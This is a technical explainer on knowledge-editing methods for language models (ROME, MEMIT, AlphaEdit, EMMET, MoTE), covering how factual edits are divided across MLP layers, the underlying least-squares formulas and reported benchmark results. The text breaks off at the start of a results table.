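# Dividing a batch of factual edits among several MLP layers: allocation rules, layer choice, edit success and side effects

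## How a fact is written into one layer of a language model

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes particular facts in a language model by directly altering a small part of its weights. It can correct an outdated office-holder or a wrong date, where retraining the whole model to fix one such item would be far too expensive. Locate-then-edit methods, a large family within the field, first identify the layers that seem most responsible for recalling facts, then compute new weights for them with a formula. Two methods set the pattern for later work. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) then introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts at once and divides each change among a block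 of neighbouring layers. Researchers disagree about how to divide the changes, but nearly every proposal uses much the same calculation inside each layer, and some later problems begin with that calculation.

### The residual stream and the layer as a memory

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small two-step network that works on each position separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

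hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ the attention output and mₗ the MLP output. The vector hₗ, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention modules and MLPs have added up to layer l. If an edit changes one MLP's output by a vector r, the stream at that layer therefore changes by exactly r. Later layers then compute their outputs from the changed stream, so the total change after them can differ from r.

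Inside the MLP, a first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming vector into a longer one, the key k. A second matrix, the output matrix W, turns the key into the value v = Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Locate-then-edit methods treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which a matrix returns the value stored under a given key. For example, a model should complete the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Ankara". To make it answer "Glasgow", an editor changes W so that the same key returns a different value. The editor reads the key at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Gazi University", and averages it over several short random texts placed before the name, so that the edit does not depend on one context.

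The choice of the last subject token rests on causal tracing, an experiment with three runs. In the first, the model reads a prompt normally and the experimenter records its internal vectors. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which spoils the prediction. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one clean vector, at one position and one layer. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, called the indirect effect, measures how much that single state contributes to recall. Meng and colleagues traced over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last subject token recovered 8.7 of those points at layer 15. The effect at that token was 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs.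 *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines the separate question of whether the layers with the largest effects are also the best layers to edit.

### Finding the target vector

The editor uses gradient descent to find the vector that means "has its headquarters in Glasgow", since nobody can write it down by hand. With all weights frozen, the editor runs the model on the prompt and adds a trial vector δ to the stream's state h at the chosen layer and token. Gradient descent then adjusts δ to reduce the loss, which is the negative log probability the model gives to "Glasgow", averaged over versions of the prompt with different random prefixes.

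Without another constraint, this search might find a vector that produces "Glasgow" but destroys everything else the model associates with the name. ROME therefore adds a second term to the loss, which *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in its statement of the common procedure. This term is a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it compares the model's predictions with and without δ on a prompt such as "Gazi University is a". A good δ changes where the model places the headquarters, but the model still identifies Gazi University as a university. MEMIT also caps the length of δ. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the search runs for 25 steps and δ may not exceed three quarters of the length of h.

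The result, z = h + δ, is the target vector, and the difference z − h is the edit residual. The model has not changed yet; z is a state that would produce the new answer if it occurred. The search takes most of the time. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues needed about 6.5 hours to find the target vectors one after another, and 0.9 hours to compute and apply the weight changes.

### The weight change for a batch of facts

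The remaining task is to find a change Δ to the output matrix W which makes the state z occur by itself. Suppose the batch holds u facts. Put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the changes in output that the editor wants for them side by side as the columns of R. When a single layer does all the work, each column of R is the edit residual of one fact. The new matrix W + Δ should then satisfy ΔK ≈ R. It should also go on returning the old values for unrelated keys, whose columns form another, much larger matrix K₀. Least squares puts the two demands into one quantity to minimise:

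‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

The double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. The first part is the error on the new facts. The second is the preservation term, which penalises any change in the layer's output on unrelated keys. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives the normal equation of the problem, in which ᵀ marks a transposed matrix:

(ΔK − R)Kᵀ + ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0

Moving RKᵀ to the right-hand side and writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ turns this into Δ(C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, and so

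Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

R determines what the edit adds to the layer's output, and Kᵀ makes that addition depend on how closely the input matches the edited keys. The inverse matrix reduces the change along directions where unrelated keys have large components, because a change there would disturb many other outputs.

Meng and colleagues derived this formula in a slightly longer way. They assumed that pretraining had left W as the best least-squares fit to all its stored pairs, wrote the normal equation for the old and new pairs together, and subtracted the equation for the old pairs alone. The shorter derivation doesn't need that assumption because it takes the old values to be whatever W currently returns. In both derivations, the old values cancel and only the old keys remain. Nobody has a list of what a model has stored, so MEMIT estimates C by running the model on Wikipedia text, averaging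 kkᵀ over 100,000 sampled keys, and multiplying the average by a constant λ that the experimenter chooses (15,000 for GPT-J). A larger λ gives old knowledge more weight relative to new knowledge.

### Why the layer delivers less than the amount requested

Since the formula balances two demands, it satisfies neither completely. For example, suppose every matrix is a single number, the key is 2, the requested change in output is 10, and the preservation constant C is 1. The formula gives Δ = 10 × 2 / (1 + 4) = 4, so the output at the edited key changes by 4 × 2 = 8 instead of the requested 10. The change falls to 5 when C = 4 and to 1 when C = 36.

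The same thing happens with real vectors. For one fact with key k and requested change r, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, show that the layer produces

Δk = [ρ / (1 + ρ)] r, where ρ = kᵀC⁻¹k

The realisation ratio follows from a standard identity for inverses, kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ = kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + ρ), where ρ = kᵀC⁻¹k. Multiplying both sides on the right by k gives the ratio, ρ / (1 + ρ). It is always below one, so the output moves in the requested direction but by less than requested. Doubling C halves ρ, so a layer that delivered 80% of the requested change (ρ = 4) would then deliver 67% (ρ = 2). The value of ρ is large when the key points in directions that are rare in ordinary text, and small when the key resembles many others.

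Two facts in the same batch can therefore fare quite differently. Liu and colleagues computed ρ for 500 edit requests and found that the 95th percentile was about 4 to 5 times the 5th on CounterFact and 48.9 times on zsRE, the two standard test sets. A wide spread in ρ does less harm when all the values are high, because the fraction is then close to one for every fact, but among low values it can determine whether an edit succeeds. In a batch of many facts, a single fraction no longer describes the outcome, because facts with similar keys also receive some of the change intended for one another.

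Making C smaller achieves more of each change but does less to preserve the model's other behavior. When Meng and colleagues varied λ in MEMIT, higher values steadily improved answers about unrelated subjects and the fluency of the text, but fewer edits succeeded. The best overall score came at a λ of around 10,000. The shortfall comes from the preservation term, so better code would not remove it.

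ROME made the opposite choice. It handles one fact at a time and treats the new pair as a hard constraint: the edited matrix must return exactly the required value v for the key k, and among all the matrices that do so ROME takes the one that least disturbs the rest. The solution is

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column times a single row, which gives the method its name. For a single fact with the same requested change, the batch formula gives ROME's update multiplied by ρ / (1 + ρ). The hard constraint seems to help when there are few edits. In the MEMIT experiments, ROME's edits survived rewording better than MEMIT's, with slightly lower specificity, and Meng and colleagues attribute the advantage to the constraint. But ROME has to apply many edits one after another, and its results were already getting worse at 32 edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli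 (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested more edits and found that ROME's success rate stays near 100% until somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, when new edits start to fail and the model abruptly forgets most of the earlier ones.

### How researchers test an edit

CounterFact, released with ROME, contains 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to write into the model. False facts make the test harder because the model is initially more likely to give a different answer, and a success cannot come from something it had already learned. One record, for example, moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow and supplies the prompts for three main scores.

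- Efficacy uses the edited prompt itself. The edit counts as a success if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara".
- Generalisation makes the same comparison on two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- Specificity uses ten prompts about other subjects that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. Here "Ankara" must stay more probable than "Glasgow".

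Many papers combine the three into one score with a harmonic mean, so a low result on any of them pulls the score down sharply. Two further measures are computed on free text that the model generates. Fluency is the entropy of the word pairs and triples in that text, and it falls when the text is repetitive. Consistency is the similarity between the model's text about the subject and Wikipedia articles about things that truly have the new property.

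The efficacy score is lenient. An edit passes if the model gives "Glasgow" 2% and "Ankara" 1%, though the model would probably say neither. Because the test compares only two words, a model whose output is noise should score near 50% on all three scores. An unedited model scores lower on efficacy (about 8% for Llama 3 8B, 22% for GPT-2 XL) because it knows the true fact. An efficacy near 50% after thousands of edits is therefore a sign of a broken model and should not be read as half the edits having worked.

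zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is an older set of questions with true answers. One record asks in what year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service (1958). Efficacy and generalisation here are stricter than on CounterFact, since the right answer must be the model's top prediction for the question and for its paraphrase. Specificity is weaker. The same record checks for damage with a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, which has nothing to do with tanks, and Meng and colleagues warned that such random questions are a poor detector, because an edit spills over mostly onto closely related subjects. Some papers describe this score as the share of answers that stay the same. An unedited Llama 3 8B scores about 32% on it, however, where a measure of sameness would give 100%, so in practice it is plain accuracy on questions that the model often gets wrong anyway.

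Gupta and colleagues edited facts in zsRE's question format and then prompted the model with sentences to complete ("The architect of Villa Kampen is"). The model failed to give the new answer in about 70% of cases, although the edit had succeeded in question form. CounterFact results therefore deserve more weight for models trained to continue text.

### One batch, or many in a row

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three settings for these tests in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*. Batch editing writes many facts in one update. Sequential editing writes single facts one after another. Sequential batch editing applies one batch after another to the same model, and the final test covers all the batches. This last setting is closest to how a maintained model would receive corrections. A common protocol is 2,000 facts in 20 batches of 100.

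In a sequence of updates, unlike in a single batch, each new update can overwrite earlier ones. The usual remedy is to store the keys of all earlier edits in a matrix Kₚ and protect them like other old knowledge, so the matrix in brackets becomes C + KₚKₚᵀ + KKᵀ. By the argument about ρ, each stored key gives more weight to preservation, so a later fact whose key resembles earlier ones receives a smaller part of its requested change.

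Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, combined stored keys with a different way of protecting the model's original knowledge. Instead of penalising changes on the unrelated keys K₀, AlphaEdit forbids them. It decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, the independent directions along which the sampled keys vary, and keeps only those with eigenvalues below 0.01, where the keys hardly vary at all. From these it builds a projection matrix P, for which PK₀ is practically zero. Any update of the form ΔP then leaves the outputs on the sampled keys as they were, however large it is. With the C term gone, the update becomes

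R Kᵀ P (Kₚ Kₚᵀ P + K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which keeps the solution stable. The layer still delivers less than the full request. Before any earlier edits exist, ρ equals the squared length of Pk, the part of the key that survives the projection, so a fact whose key lies mostly in protected directions gets little of its change.

Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100, efficacy was 98.9% with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. The difference was much smaller on GPT-J (99.8% against 98.6%), so AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model. Specificity on Llama 3 was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit's projection guarantees unchanged outputs only for keys like those in its sample of general text, and the keys for neighbours of an edited subject evidently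 fall partly outside that range.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code and obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity at 2,000 edits. They could not reproduce the scores for generated text. Consistency on Llama 3 was 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper, and the edited models wrote incoherent text. A fault in the code's text generator explained part of the gap, but the scores after editing stayed low when they replaced the generator. The method failed on two newer models, where efficacy was 48.9% (Phi-3) and 45.3% (Gemma-2). For Gemma-2, they suspect a normalisation step after the MLP. This step rescales the MLP's output before it joins the residual stream, so changing the output by r no longer changes the stream by r.

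Suresh and Hariharan's longer runs are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested had an efficacy of 48% to 49%, which indicates a broken model, yet GPT-J's efficacy was 97.8% after 10,000. It would be strange if 5,000 more edits had repaired it, and they leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The slower decline in general ability is easier to believe. Over the 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

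## MEMIT's even split over a block of layers

MEMIT can divide a change among several neighbouring layers because the residual stream is a sum. Applying hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ repeatedly, up to the last edited layer L, gives

h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + … + a_L) + (m₁ + … + m_L)

Every MLP up to layer L contributes one term to the hidden state h_L, so Meng and colleagues reasoned that several of them could share a desired change. If the edit needs a change r, one MLP can add r or five MLPs can add r/5 each, and the layers after L would receive the same vector if the other terms stayed fixed. But a change at layer 4 alters the input of layers 5 to L, which then add something slightly different, so MEMIT measures h_L again after each update.

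### The procedure, layer by layer

In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to select layers 3 to 8, so L is 8. The procedure runs as follows.

1. With all weights frozen, find the target vector z for every fact in the batch. Each z is a state at layer L, at the last token of the subject, and it stays fixed from here on.
2. Start at the shallowest layer of the block. Run the model with its current weights and record, for every fact, the key at this layer and the state h_L that the model now has at the end of the block.
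3. Set the share of layer l to rₗ = (z − h_L) / (L − l + 1).
4. Put the keys and shares of all facts into the batch formula, and add the resulting weight change Δₗ to the layer's output matrix.
5. Move one layer deeper and repeat from step 2.

Each layer has its own preservation matrix Cₗ, estimated from that layer's keys, but each fact has only one target, z, for the state at layer 8. The edits to layers 3 to 7 only have to add vectors that move that state closer to z. The layers after 8 keep their weights, so a state that produced "Glasgow" during the search in step 1 should still produce it after the edit.

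The order from shallow to deep matters because a weight change affects only the layers above it. Later updates to layers 4 to 8 don't change the key at layer 3, so the update to layer 3 still fits it. In the opposite order, updating layer 3 would shift the keys at layers 4 to 8 after the editor had fitted those layers to the old keys.

Meng and colleagues define the goal as choosing all the matrices Δₗ together to minimize the squared distance between z and the edited h_L. Their procedure computes the matrices one layer at a time instead of solving this joint problem. It uses a fixed rule to set each layer's share of the change and never returns to an earlier layer.

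### Why the divisor counts the remaining layers

The divisor L − l + 1 is the number of layers still to be edited, including the current one. In a block of five it takes the values 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The remaining residual shrinks along with the divisor, so each layer supplies an equal share of the original edit residual, provided that every layer delivers its share in full and the contributions reach layer L unchanged. The first layer supplies 1/5 and leaves 4/5. The second supplies a quarter of 4/5, which is again 1/5, and leaves 3/5. The last three layers supply a third of 3/5, half of 2/5 and all of the final 1/5.

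The same argument works for a block of any size n. If j layers remain, including the current one, and j/n of the original edit residual is still missing, the current layer's share is (j/n)/j = 1/n, leaving (j − 1)/n for the next layer. The first layer starts with the whole residual, n/n, so every layer's share is 1/n.

However, the preservation term keeps layers from producing the full change assigned to them. The table shows how the rule then divides the edit across a block of five layers, assuming for simplicity that all layers have the same realisation ratio. Each entry is a share, given as a percentage of the original edit residual.

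| Layer in the block | Divisor | Share at 100% delivery | Share at 80% delivery | Share at 50% delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Second | 4 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| Third | 3 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 32.8 |
| Fifth | 1 | 20.0 | 29.6 | 49.2 |
| Still missing at the end | | 0.0 | 5.9 | 24.6 |

If each layer delivers a fraction c of its assigned change, editing a single layer would leave 20% of the total change missing at c = 0.8 and 50% at c = 0.5. Five layers leave much less, (1 − c/5)(1 − c/4)(1 − c/3)(1 − c/2)(1 − c), because the remaining gap is measured again before each layer's share is set. Later layers can therefore make up for any shortfall except the last layer's. Remeasuring also corrects for overshoot. If a contribution from layer 4 grows on its way to layer 8, the measured gap is smaller than expected and the later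 shares shrink.

The split is even only when each layer delivers all of the change assigned to it, and Meng and colleagues describe each layer's share as an "approximately-equal portion". If each layer delivers 50%, the last layer contributes about two and a half times as much as the first, compared with about one and a half times at 80%. This makes their experiment with the preservation constant λ harder to interpret, because a higher λ both weakens the edit and shifts a larger share of it to the later layers of the block.

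### What happens if the residual is computed only once

The formula for the share is easy to misread because Meng and colleagues write the numerator as z − h_L, without marking that h_L changes from one layer to the next. They indicate the change elsewhere, by calling the residual "remaining" in the surrounding text and by running each layer with updated weights in their algorithm. Liu and colleagues state the formula unambiguously. Their numerator uses the state at layer L after the updates to all earlier layers and a new forward pass, and their divisor is the number of layers not yet edited. This divisor also works for blocks with gaps. For layers 3, 5 and 8, it is 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the shares equal, whereas L − l + 1 would give 6, 4 and 1.

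If an editor computed the edit residual once but kept the changing divisor, the shares for five layers would be 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 of the original residual. They add up to 137/60, or about 2.28 times the intended change, with 44% of the total from the last layer and 9% from the first. For GPT-J's six layers, the sum is 2.45. If the layers delivered their shares accurately, the state would land far beyond z, in a region that was never tested in the search for z. On GPT-J, an edit residual at MEMIT's cap would grow to 1.8 times the length of the original state. To avoid the extra forward passes, an editor could instead divide the original residual by five at every layer of a five-layer block.

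Several later papers print the short formula, which taken literally computes the residual only once, but recompute the residual after every layer in practice. *CAKE* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents MEMIT's rule as a "total residual" divided by L − l + 1, but its own algorithm, which replaces the equal shares with weighted ones, recomputes the residual after each layer. The paper explains that allocating the residual once at the start is fragile because updates to early layers shift the model's internal states and change how later contributions propagate.

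A 2026 editor for mixture-of-experts models, MoTE, uses the one-time version. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) introduces MoTE, which collects activations and solves for an update only at the last layer of the block, L. For each earlier layer l, it divides that solution by L − l + 1 and applies the result. Maksimov and colleagues write that this gives the largest share to the last layer, "mirroring the original MEMIT schedule", but the original schedule gives equal shares when delivery is perfect. For the block they edit in Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 3 to 7, MoTE's factors add up to 2.28.

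Their experiments partly test the shortcut through a comparison with MoEEdit, an earlier editor that Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed for the same kind of model. MoEEdit collects activations again at every layer and finds each layer's update by adjusting one expert at a time. Maksimov and colleagues wrote 1,000 CounterFact facts into Qwen3-30B-A3B with four methods and timed each method, excluding the search for target vectors.

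| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit, layer by layer | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 477 |
| Same solver, one-time spreading | 83.5 | 69.8 | 83.6 | 105 |
| Exact solver, one-time spreading | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 | 82 |
| MoTE, one-time spreading | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 77 |

With the solver unchanged, the shortcut lowered efficacy by 14 points and generalisation by 17. Part of the efficacy loss probably comes from the solver, which stops after a few rounds and leaves an error that later layers can no longer correct. The exact solver recovered most of the lost efficacy but none of the lost generalisation.

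The unedited model scores 84.5% on specificity, and the two simple one-time methods stay within a point of that, so there is no sign of an overshoot. This is probably because the early layers contribute little in the intended direction. The shortcut reuses a weight change that the editor fitted to the keys of layer 7, and the keys at layers 3 to 6 are different vectors. The sum of 2.28 is therefore only nominal here. Because the experiment changed both the residual and the keys, it cannot show how much harm a one-time residual would do on its own.

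MoTE recovers most of the lost generalisation by restricting the update to the main directions along which the experts' weights vary, and it runs about six times as fast as MoEEdit. But it disturbs the router more. Gu and colleagues measure this by dividing the number of experts a layer selects both before and after editing by the number it selects at either time. On unrelated prompts, this overlap in layers 11 to 40 was 87% to 90% with MoEEdit and 66% to 70% with MoTE. Maksimov and colleagues suspect that the restriction to a few directions causes the extra disturbance, which leaves the role of the one-time shares unclear.

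### Does spreading reduce the change to the model?

Meng and colleagues justify the even split in one sentence, citing a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2020) that edits are more robust when the parameters change less. They imply that many small changes add up to less than one large change, but whether this is true depends on how one measures the total.

For squared lengths, a short proof supports them. Let n layers contribute vectors rₗ that must add up to r, and write each as rₗ = r/n + eₗ, where eₗ is its departure from an equal share. The departures sum to zero, so the cross terms vanish and

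‖r₁‖² + … + ‖rₙ‖² = ‖r‖²/n + ‖e₁‖² + … + ‖eₙ‖²

Any unequal split raises the sum of the squared lengths of the layers' contributions. With five layers, an equal split reduces this sum to one fifth of its value for a single layer. The sum of the lengths themselves doesn't change, because five contributions of length 1/5 add up to 1, the same as one contribution of length 1.

The proof also concerns what the layers add to the stream, whereas Zhu's finding concerns the weights. To get from one to the other, take the update for a single fact, Δₗ = rₗkₗᵀ(Cₗ + kₗkₗᵀ)⁻¹. Its size is

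‖Δₗ‖ = gₗ‖rₗ‖, where gₗ = ‖Cₗ⁻¹kₗ‖ / (1 + ρₗ)

Here ρₗ is the quantity kₗᵀCₗ⁻¹kₗ that determines the layer's realisation ratio, and gₗ is the weight change per unit of requested output. The total squared weight change is smallest when the shares are proportional to 1/gₗ². These shares are equal only if gₗ is the same at every layer, which requires the layers to have similar keys and preservation matrices, or differences that cancel.

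When layers differ in g, an even split can require a larger total squared weight change than editing one layer alone. Suppose one layer has g = 1 and another has g = 2. Editing only the layer with g = 1 gives a total of 1, while the even split gives 1/4 + 4/4 = 1.25. The best division assigns 80% to the layer with g = 1 and gives 0.8.

The size of the weight change is only a proxy for damage. The squared change in a layer's output on unrelated keys, which the update equation penalises, is more relevant. For a single fact this equals ‖dₗ‖²/ρₗ, where dₗ is the change that the layer actually delivers at the edited key. By this measure, the least harmful way to deliver a given total change is to divide it in proportion to ρₗ, so that a layer whose key stands out more from ordinary text delivers more of the change. MEMIT computes everything needed to find ρₗ but does not use it to set the shares.

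Liu and Zhang reach the even split from a more general problem. They give each layer a weight wₗ for its importance and a matrix Mₗ that describes how a small change at layer l comes out at layer L. They then minimise the sum of ‖rₗ‖²/wₗ on the condition that the transported contributions, Mₗrₗ, add up to the edit residual R. The solution is

rₗ = wₗMₗᵀ(w₁M₁M₁ᵀ + … + wₙMₙMₙᵀ)⁻¹R

If all the weights are equal and every Mₗ is the identity matrix, this reduces to R/n. MEMIT's rule therefore assumes that all layers in the block are equally suitable and that contributions pass through later layers unchanged. CAKE drops the first assumption by taking its weights from causal tracing scores. It keeps the second because the full matrices Mₗ take too much computation for a large model.

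Spreading should also do less to protect closely related facts, such as the true neighbours in CounterFact's specificity test, than facts about random subjects. In a single-fact edit, each layer's output for another key k′ changes by sₗrₗ, where rₗ is the layer's share of r and sₗ measures how strongly k′ overlaps with the edited key at that layer. These changes all lie along r, because every share is a fraction of r. If they reach layer L unchanged, the even split disturbs the other fact by r times the average of the sₗ. Accidental overlaps that are positive at some layers and negative at others mostly cancel. But if the key of the Turkish Historical Society resembles that of Gazi University to the same degree at all five layers, the five small disturbances add up to the one that a single layer would have caused.

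*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examines edited models by breaking an answer's final score into the parts that each module contributes. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the contribution of its single edited layer 35-fold. MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers, changed each layer's contribution much less. The change was modest in a model edited at layers 13 to 17 and barely visible in another edited at layers 4 to 8. In both models, attention modules in later layers still greatly amplified the edited fact, as they did after ROME's edits.

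Spreading edits over several layers can still help, even if the stated reason for it is incomplete. In MEMIT's own comparison of different blocks, those with more layers did better on all three main scores. Part of the benefit may come from the repeated correction of shortfalls, which Meng and colleagues do not offer as a reason.

### The results for 10,000 edits

MEMIT became the standard method because of its results on large batches. Meng and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, ROME, fine-tuning and MEND. The fine-tuning baseline trained only layer 21, with a penalty on large weights. MEND uses an auxiliary network, trained in advance, to turn gradients into weight changes. They also used MEMIT to edit GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

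| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

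MEND left GPT-J almost unchanged, while ROME broke the model, leaving three scores near 50%. Fine-tuning added the new facts but made the model's text much less fluent. Only MEMIT combined high efficacy with fluent output.

MEMIT also lowered GPT-J's specificity from 83.5% to 73.7%. GPT-J lost 29% of its margin over random guessing (9.8 of 33.5 points), and GPT-NeoX lost 34%. The damage to neighbouring facts was considerable, although far smaller than with fine-tuning.

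On GPT-J, MEMIT edited six layers, with λ at 15,000, and capped the edit residual at 75% of the length of the original state. On GPT-NeoX, it edited five layers (6 to 10), with λ at 20,000, and capped the residual at 30%. Each layer's equal share of the residual could therefore be at most 12.5% of the length of the state on GPT-J and 6% on GPT-NeoX. The tighter cap may explain some of the lower efficacy on GPT-NeoX, the larger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

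On zsRE, 10,000 edits raised GPT-J's efficacy from 26.4% to 96.7% and its generalisation from 25.8% to 89.7%. Specificity, the weak point of that test, barely changed (27.0% to 26.6%). Two small demonstrations also used true facts. In the first, MEMIT inserted the winners of the November 2022 US elections, and GPT-J then passed the efficacy test for all of them and the paraphrase test for 94%. In the second, MEMIT inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

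Meng and colleagues made 300 edits in each of 27 categories of fact and found some categories harder to change than others. The sport an athlete plays was hard to change with every method they tried. For that category, and for the company that owns a product, there was also a trade-off between generalisation and specificity with MEMIT. When they mixed two categories in one batch, the scores stayed close to the average of the two categories edited separately, across four such mixtures of up to 700 edits.

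These experiments show that MEMIT as a whole worked on large batches. They don't show that the even split was the reason, because no competing method differed from MEMIT only in how it divided the change among layers. ROME edited one layer, but it also imposed a hard constraint and edited the facts one after another.

MEMIT's side effects were much worse when edits were applied in successive batches. Liu and colleagues used it to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in 20 batches of 100. Efficacy stayed high, but specificity fell to 63.7%, ten points below Meng's result for 10,000 facts in a single batch. The same protocol nearly broke Llama 3 8B, on which MEMIT had also done badly in the AlphaEdit experiments.

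Li and colleagues partly blame the division itself. They derive an upper bound on the error of each weight update that grows with the batch size, the number of successive edits and the distance over which the editor distributes the residual. But AlphaEdit avoids the collapse on Llama 3 while keeping MEMIT's even split. It changes only how the update protects old knowledge.

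## Editing one layer compared with editing several

The experiments by Meng and colleagues could not separate the effect of MEMIT's equation from the effect of spreading each change over several layers. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied both ROME's and MEMIT's equations to a single layer and to a block of layers. They argue that researchers should compare new editors with MEMIT's equation and study how edits are distributed over layers as a separate subject.

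### Two independent choices

Gupta and colleagues describe ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the preservation-memorization objective. The methods differ only in that ROME imposes the new facts with a hard constraint and MEMIT with a least-squares fit.

The number of layers to edit is a separate choice from the equation. ROME's and MEMIT's equations each compute a weight change for one layer from a key and a requested change in output, which can be the whole edit residual or one layer's share of it. ROME's equation can therefore be used with MEMIT's even split across layers, and MEMIT's equation can be used on a single layer. As far as Gupta and colleagues knew, nobody had tried either combination. In theory, one advantage of spreading a ROME edit over several layers is that ROME's constraint makes each layer produce its full share, so the shares stay equal if the contributions reach the last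 layer unchanged.

### EMMET, a hard constraint for a whole batch

ROME's constraint covers one fact. Gupta and colleagues extended it to a batch in EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing algorithm for Transformers), which requires ΔK = R for all the facts at once. They solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔC = ΛKᵀ, where Λ holds one column of multipliers per fact, and so Δ = ΛKᵀC⁻¹. The condition ΔK = R then fixes Λ as R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹, which gives

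Δ = R (KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

For a single fact, KᵀC⁻¹K is the number ρ, and the formula is the same as ROME's. For a batch, it is a matrix with one row and one column per fact, and its entries measure how similar the facts' keys are. If two keys are almost the same but their requested changes differ, an exact solution needs a very large weight change to produce both, and the matrix becomes hard to invert accurately. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, so in general no weight matrix can produce 10,000 separate requested changes exactly.

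EMMET at first matched MEMIT only up to batches of 256 facts. Gupta and colleagues then added αI to the matrix before inverting it, with α = 0.1, and the two methods scored almost identically up to 10,000 facts. A short identity explains why:

(KᵀC⁻¹K + αI)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹ = Kᵀ(αC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying both sides on the left by the first bracket and on the right by the last one gives KᵀC⁻¹KKᵀ + αKᵀ on each side, which confirms the identity. The identity's right-hand side, multiplied by R, is MEMIT's update with αC in place of C. The stabilised EMMET therefore no longer enforces its constraint and is the same as MEMIT with a tenth of the preservation weight.

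Gupta and colleagues also found that both methods reach the same peak score, but EMMET needs a larger preservation weight. They attribute this to EMMET's stronger constraint. The identity implies that EMMET needs a weight ten times larger, without assuming any difference between the methods. It also makes the near-equal scores weak evidence about hard constraints in large batches, because the stabilised version of EMMET doesn't have a hard constraint.

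### Single facts

Gupta and colleagues first compared editing one layer with editing a block of layers by making 1,000 CounterFact edits one at a time, testing each in a model with no other edits. They edited layer 17 or layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL, layer 5 or layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, and layer 5 or layers 4 to 8 in Llama 2 7B. Efficacy was above 99.5% in every case.

| Model and equation | Generalisation, one layer | Generalisation, block | Specificity, one layer | Specificity, block |
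|---|---|---|---|---|
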